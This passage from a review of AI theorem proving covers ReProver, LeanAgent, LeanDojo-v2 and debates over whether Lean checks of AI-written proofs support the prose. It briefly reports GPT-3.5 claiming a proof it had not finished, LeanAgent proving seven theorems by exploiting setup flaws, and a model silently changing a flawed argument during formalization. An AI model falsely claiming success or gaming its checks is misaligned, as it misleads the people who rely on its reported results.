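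The quaternion example shows how that can happen, but the drop doesn't measure memorization alone. `tidy` learned from no data, so it had nothing to memorize, yet it lost more than three quarters of its score. The second set must therefore be harder for other reasons too. One likely reason is that theorems whose proofs need no premise can appear only in the random set. Some of ReProver's drop probably comes from memorization, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

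Retrieval was mainly meant to help with unfamiliar premises, but it added 3.1 percentage points on the unseen-premise split and 3.6 on the random split, or about 62 and 72 theorems. The gain on the unseen-premise split was larger in relative terms, at 13% compared with 8%. Without retrieval, the prover still proved 23.2% of the theorems in that split. It may have found proofs that avoided the new premise, or guessed the premise's name, since names in Mathlib follow regular conventions. When the team repeated the experiment in Lean 4, which was then replacing Lean 3, the gains were similar, at 3.7 points on the unseen-premise split and 4.1 on the random split.

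GPT-4's low score reflects what language models could do at the time. The comparison was also uneven, because ReProver had trained on Mathlib proofs while GPT-4 received only a prompt asking for 35 tactics. However, GPT-4's training data may have included some of the test proofs.

The evidence that ReProver needs little compute is stronger than the evidence that retrieval helps. Its training took 5 A100-days, compared with the 50 that Evariste needed to learn from human proofs alone. On miniF2F, ReProver scored 26.5% with one attempt per problem, close to the 25.9% of an earlier prover that also learned without feedback from Lean. Evariste scored 41.0%, but with 64 attempts per problem and far more training.

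The team also tested ReProver on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook exercises written in Lean. It proved 48 of the 349 theorems, including 39 that had no earlier Lean proof. The team contributed these 39 proofs to ProofNet, which helped its maintainers find and fix problems in the formal statements of seven theorems. Lean can't judge whether a formal statement is faithful to the original exercise, but here trying to prove the statements helped people check.

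In a smaller trial, Yang and colleagues connected ChatGPT to LeanDojo and asked it to prove that a + b + c = a + c + b. The GPT-3.5 version rewrote the goal four times, ending with the original goal, and then wrote that it had proved the theorem, although LeanDojo had marked the proof as unfinished. The GPT-4 version completed the proof, but ChatGPT failed on most of the theorems the team tried.

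### LeanAgent: learning one repository after another

ReProver learned from one version of a single library, Mathlib. Mathematicians also write Lean in separate repositories, often devoted to one theorem or textbook, with definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. A prover can train on each new repository, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *LeanAgent* (Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes a system that extends ReProver to a growing set of repositories.

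LeanAgent first orders the repositories by difficulty. It scores each theorem's difficulty as e^S, where S is the number of steps in its proof, because the number of possible proofs grows roughly exponentially with length. It labels the lowest-scoring third of the theorems easy, the next third medium and the rest hard. The repository with the most easy theorems comes first.

The exponential makes no difference to these categories, because sorting by e^S puts theorems in the same order as sorting by S. The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a deep theorem can have a one-line proof that cites an even deeper one. LeanAgent orders repositories by their number of easy theorems, not their proportion, so a large repository can come early even if most of its theorems are hard.

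LeanAgent then trains ReProver's retriever on each repository in turn for one extra epoch (one pass through the data). Longer training would teach the retriever more about the new repository but would risk overwriting what it had learned from earlier ones. After each round, LeanAgent tries to prove the repository's *sorry theorems*, which are stated in Lean but have the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. It stores any proofs it finds in a database, so they are available for later training.

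LeanAgent's main result is that it proved 155 sorry theorems across 23 repositories. According to the abstract, many of these theorems are "from advanced mathematics". However, the paper's table gives rounded percentages for each repository, which imply that about 99 of the 155 came from miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems left unproved so that people can test provers on them. The other 22 repositories account for about 56 theorems, or between two and three each on average.

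By the same calculation, the original ReProver proved about 127 theorems, and a version trained on all the repositories at once proved about 133. The second is the better comparison because it had access to the same material as LeanAgent. Training on the new data all at once therefore added about six theorems, and LeanAgent's method added about 22 more. This is some evidence for learning gradually, although rounding could shift each total slightly.

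LeanAgent also proved seven theorems by exploiting flaws in the setup, without establishing what the theorems were meant to state. The 155 theorems reported in the ICLR version do not seem to include these. The October 2024 preprint reported 162, seven more.

### LeanDojo-v2

By 2025, the tools that had grown out of LeanDojo were mostly separate research projects, some out of date and most awkward to install. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one library for researchers and for mathematicians with little programming experience. A user chooses one or more Lean repositories, and the library extracts their data, trains a model on it and tries to prove the theorems whose proofs are missing and marked `sorry`. The model can be LeanAgent's retriever or almost any open language model, and it can search for a proof one tactic at a time or write the whole proof at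 once. Users can also call large models over the internet instead of training and running a model locally.

The library comes with Lean4Code, an editor that offers many of these functions through buttons and forms. Hsiang and colleagues cut the time needed to install the software for suggesting tactics from more than ten minutes in the earlier LeanCopilot to a few seconds. Their paper describes the software but reports no proof rates, so it doesn't show how much training on a particular repository helps.

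Hsiang and colleagues call such training "essential" because, they say, even the strongest models struggle to generate tactics for harder problems. That claim is out of date. Although the paper appeared in November 2026, the claim probably dates from 2025, when they presented the library at the NeurIPS conference with nearly the same abstract.

By late November 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had solved 264 problems on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard. One was the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians settled only in 2025. The benchmark's organizers had hoped most of its problems would be too hard for public models at launch.

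Specialized training is not always necessary. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a general coding agent that ran Claude Opus 4.5 without extra training and was one of the agents that solved the full 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. The agent did have a tool for finding relevant theorems, so retrieval remained useful.

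## Formal and natural-language reasoning from 2024 to 2026

Researchers who favoured formal reasoning and researchers who trained models on prose met at workshops at the large machine-learning conferences, including MATH-AI, which takes place each year at NeurIPS. Its 2024 panel included Dawn Song, a coauthor of the position paper; Jeremy Avigad, a logician and early user of Lean; Noam Brown, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI; and Junehyuk Jung. NeurIPS's *Panel* (2024) lists the participants but does not report what they argued, so their views have to come from their own publications.

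In July 2025, Yang invited papers for the next MATH-AI workshop and added, "Formal and informal are both welcome!" (*MATH-AI workshop @ NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). A workshop at ICML that month also covered both. Its themes included theorem proving, autoformalization and ordinary problem solving, and its speakers included Avigad, Leo de Moura and Swarat Chaudhuri (ICML, 2025). Chaudhuri, another of the position paper's authors, was on a panel with Martin Vechev and Chi Jin at NeurIPS that December, but NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion #2* (2025) again gives only names. By then he was at Google DeepMind as well as the University of Texas, according to MATH-AI (2025).

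That year, Jin had coauthored Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs in Lean. Vechev had coauthored *Proof or Bluff?*, in which human graders marked proofs that language models wrote in prose for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model in the paper scored below 5%. Given these results, the position paper's doubts about informal training still looked well founded in the spring of 2025.

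### Gold medals in prose

In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The model worked from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language within the contest's time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked them. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model that worked without tools, and three former medallists marked each of its proofs. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean, and some of its solutions took up to three days.

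Harmonic's Aristotle, a formal system that combines informal reasoning with Lean, also solved five of the six problems. But the natural-language results showed that a model could solve problems much harder than those on the AIME without a proof assistant.

Models also became better judges of written proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) trained a language model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then used its grades as the reward for training a prover. The resulting system scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The method resembles AlphaProof's training loop, with a language model instead of Lean checking the proofs. Such a grader is far less reliable than Lean, because it makes mistakes that a prover can learn to exploit. The position paper had left open whether informal checking could be good enough to train a prover, and this result showed that it could.

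A few experts can read and mark every answer to six Olympiad problems, but checking a system's work is much harder when it produces hundreds of research papers.

### Discovery first, Lean afterwards

The largest results of 2026 were also proved first and formalized afterward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the famous question about them is whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running an internal model took 88 hours to find a proof that they can, given a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof and checking it in Lean.

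GPT-6 Astra was able to do the translation, although OpenAI calls the internal model significantly more capable. The agents could run code, and some may have used Lean during the search, but according to OpenAI the formalization came after the discovery.

The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, is an even clearer case. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. The company published both on 26 October. The position paper predicted that AI would make its discoveries inside a formal system, but in these two cases the formal system served as a check at the end.

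Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to prove similar breakdowns for two related systems of fluid equations, and they verified the proofs in Lean before posting them. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they held back a further result because its verification was unfinished.

Formalizing first and publishing second is practical only if formalizing is quick. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) illustrates how the speed has changed. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with AI, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its system had generated in 11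 days.

### Why a model can prove a theorem and fail to write it in Lean

A benchmark from June 2026 seems to contradict all this. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, the branch that deals with limits, continuity and infinite processes. Half came from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote each statement in Lean, and three others translated it back into ordinary mathematics to check that its meaning was unchanged. At least two of the three had to approve it.

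One exam question shows why this was necessary. It asks for a proof that a closed convex set in a certain kind of space contains a point nearest to any given point. The formal version adds the assumption that the set is nonempty. Readers of the exam take this for granted, but the theorem is false without it.

The team tested 14 models on the formal version and also asked three of them for prose proofs. Each of the three had one attempt per theorem in prose and 32 in Lean. GPT-5.5 graded the prose proofs.

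| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, prose | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, proving 16 undergraduate theorems and 5 doctoral ones with eight attempts at each. It also graded the prose proofs and surely passed some faulty ones. But the gap between the prose and Lean results would close only if it was wrong about almost all of GLM-5.1's 165 successes.

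The most common faults were incomplete proofs and references to Mathlib theorems that don't exist, often with names the model had guessed from the library's conventions. Each attempt was a single output of at most 32,000 tokens, and Pu and colleagues describe no step in which a model could read Lean's error messages and try again. Such a step matters because Lean reports an unknown name immediately, and searching the library will often find the right one.

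Mathematicians who formalize their own papers work under much better conditions. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes starting in February 2026 with a collaborator and general-purpose language models, and formalizing two of their joint papers in Lean within a month. The code was very poor at first but has since improved greatly. More than a dozen colleagues have now verified their own papers, and one who had never used Lean before March has produced several million lines of code.

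Mitchell Taylor works in analysis too, so the subject can't explain the difference. These mathematicians use the strongest available models and start from proofs they have already written. The benchmark models also had to find the proof and write it without help. Taylor gives no failure rate, and people whose attempts failed are less likely to write about them. Even so, the low scores in *MA-ProofBench* seem to be better evidence of how well models write Lean unaided than of whether AI can formalize analysis.

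About ten hours of classes prepared Taylor to check that the formal versions of the papers were right, while the models wrote the proofs. Taylor also uses Lean during research. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and verifying one makes it safer to take risks with the next.

### What a Lean check establishes

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, which claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, uses them to explain what a reader should ask before trusting such a claim:

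1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree? (The kernel is the small program inside Lean that does the actual checking.)

The first question is the hardest to automate. The post gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

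A Lean expert can spot the missing condition in two lines, but the definitions alone for a modern theorem may run to thousands of lines. Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the trickiest ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because the theorem would be false if a faulty definition had left a group off the list. An extra group would not make the theorem false, so the proof can't rule out every mistake.

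Around 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, according to the post, though it also gives a count of 290, which is 40%. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. That leaves about 250 papers, roughly a third of the release, whose code at least states the main result.

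OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. If the papers with Lean code had the same retraction rate as the 432 without it, we would expect about two retractions among them, so having none could easily be luck. A better reason to trust a verified paper is that Lean doesn't accept sign errors in a proof.

Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

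A Lean file can assume any statement as an axiom, including the theorem it is meant to prove. Lean's Comparator tool addresses this by checking the proof file against a separate file that states the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. It can also run a second kernel, written separately from Lean's own.

A second kernel is useful because the first can have faults. In August 2026, de Moura published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, a fault that can make the kernel accept a false theorem. The bug was in the program, and there is more reason to trust the logic behind it. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that set theory and a type theory like Lean's can each be encoded in the other, provided the set theory also assumes certain very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore imply one in that slightly stronger set theory.

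Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what a website found when it applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems relied on an axiom that the site had not listed. Thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. In this small sample from one site, the kernels were the most reliable part of the process, and people's English descriptions of the results were the least reliable.

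### Does the Lean proof support the prose?

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Scientific American reported that the company had certified it in Lean, which "all but guarantees its correctness". Here "its" could refer to the theorem, the Lean proof or the 166-page paper.

According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the code, the Lean theorems are statements C and D of the official prize problem, which both allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without one, and Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the forced version a controversial loophole. A Lean statement can be entirely faithful to the official wording and still not be the question that mathematicians cared about most. No proof assistant could have resolved this ambiguity, because it is in the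 wording of the prize.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raise a different objection. They accept that Lean has established the theorem, but argue that this gives no assurance about the prose proof. A simple example explains why. Suppose a student wants to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1, and factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it silently used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and its formal proof was valid, but the student's proof was still wrong.

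They then found places where OpenAI's paper and code differ. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a smooth function. The lemma bounds the solution and its first m derivatives by those of F:

- In the paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- In Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The paper and the Lean code both break F into waves and add up their contributions. The paper's argument requires only that the terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is just enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean code requires the inverse fourth power, so it needs one more derivative and gives a weaker bound.

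The paper and the Lean code also use different methods to bound the pressure of the fluid. The paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the Lean code uses an easier version of that theorem and compensates with another inequality. The resulting bounds are hard to compare.

Neither discrepancy is evidence of an error in the prose, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly do not claim there is one. Since Lean accepted the final theorem, the theorem can't depend on the sharper bound in Lemma 8.6. But a mathematician who wants to use that lemma elsewhere can't rely on the Lean code for it.

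OpenAI describes the repository fairly carefully, as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't imply that the code follows the papers step by step. The objection applies more strongly to readers who assume that it does. It also matters for anyone trying to learn from the proof. Mathematicians told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof but had gained very little understanding from it. Most of them will try to understand it by reading the prose, which Lean has not checked.

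Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a good translator will fail on an ordinary paper. Theorem proving is also undecidable, yet provers still prove theorems. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in the two passages, it described each one in a little over three minutes. Comparing prose with code may therefore be another job that AI can do quickly, though a person would still have to confirm the results.

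### More proofs than people can read

OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 results, and no group of referees could check work at that pace. This is the position paper's strongest argument for formal verification, and it applies sooner than the paper could reasonably have predicted. Natural-language reasoning has produced far more mathematics than the paper considered likely, so there is now much more to be checked formally.

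Some mathematicians doubt that checking a proof by computer is enough to know a theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this an appeal to authority, because he thinks knowing that a theorem is true requires working through the proof oneself. By that standard, most of what any mathematician believes rests on authority, because nobody works through every theorem they cite. Lean at least lets anyone with a large enough computer repeat the check.

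DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that theorems become accepted through a social process in which people read, criticize and use them. They now add that human attention is limited and a flood of unread papers will exhaust it. This is a serious objection to publishing 722 papers at once, but a weaker objection to Lean, because a reader who knows a theorem is correct can focus on whether it is interesting and why it is true.

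Some supporters of formalization want it to go more slowly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally, and they sympathize with the aim of formalizing all known mathematics. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do so as fast as possible, and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. The 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem illustrate the risk. If other projects build on them before anyone has read them carefully, a mistake in one definition could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.
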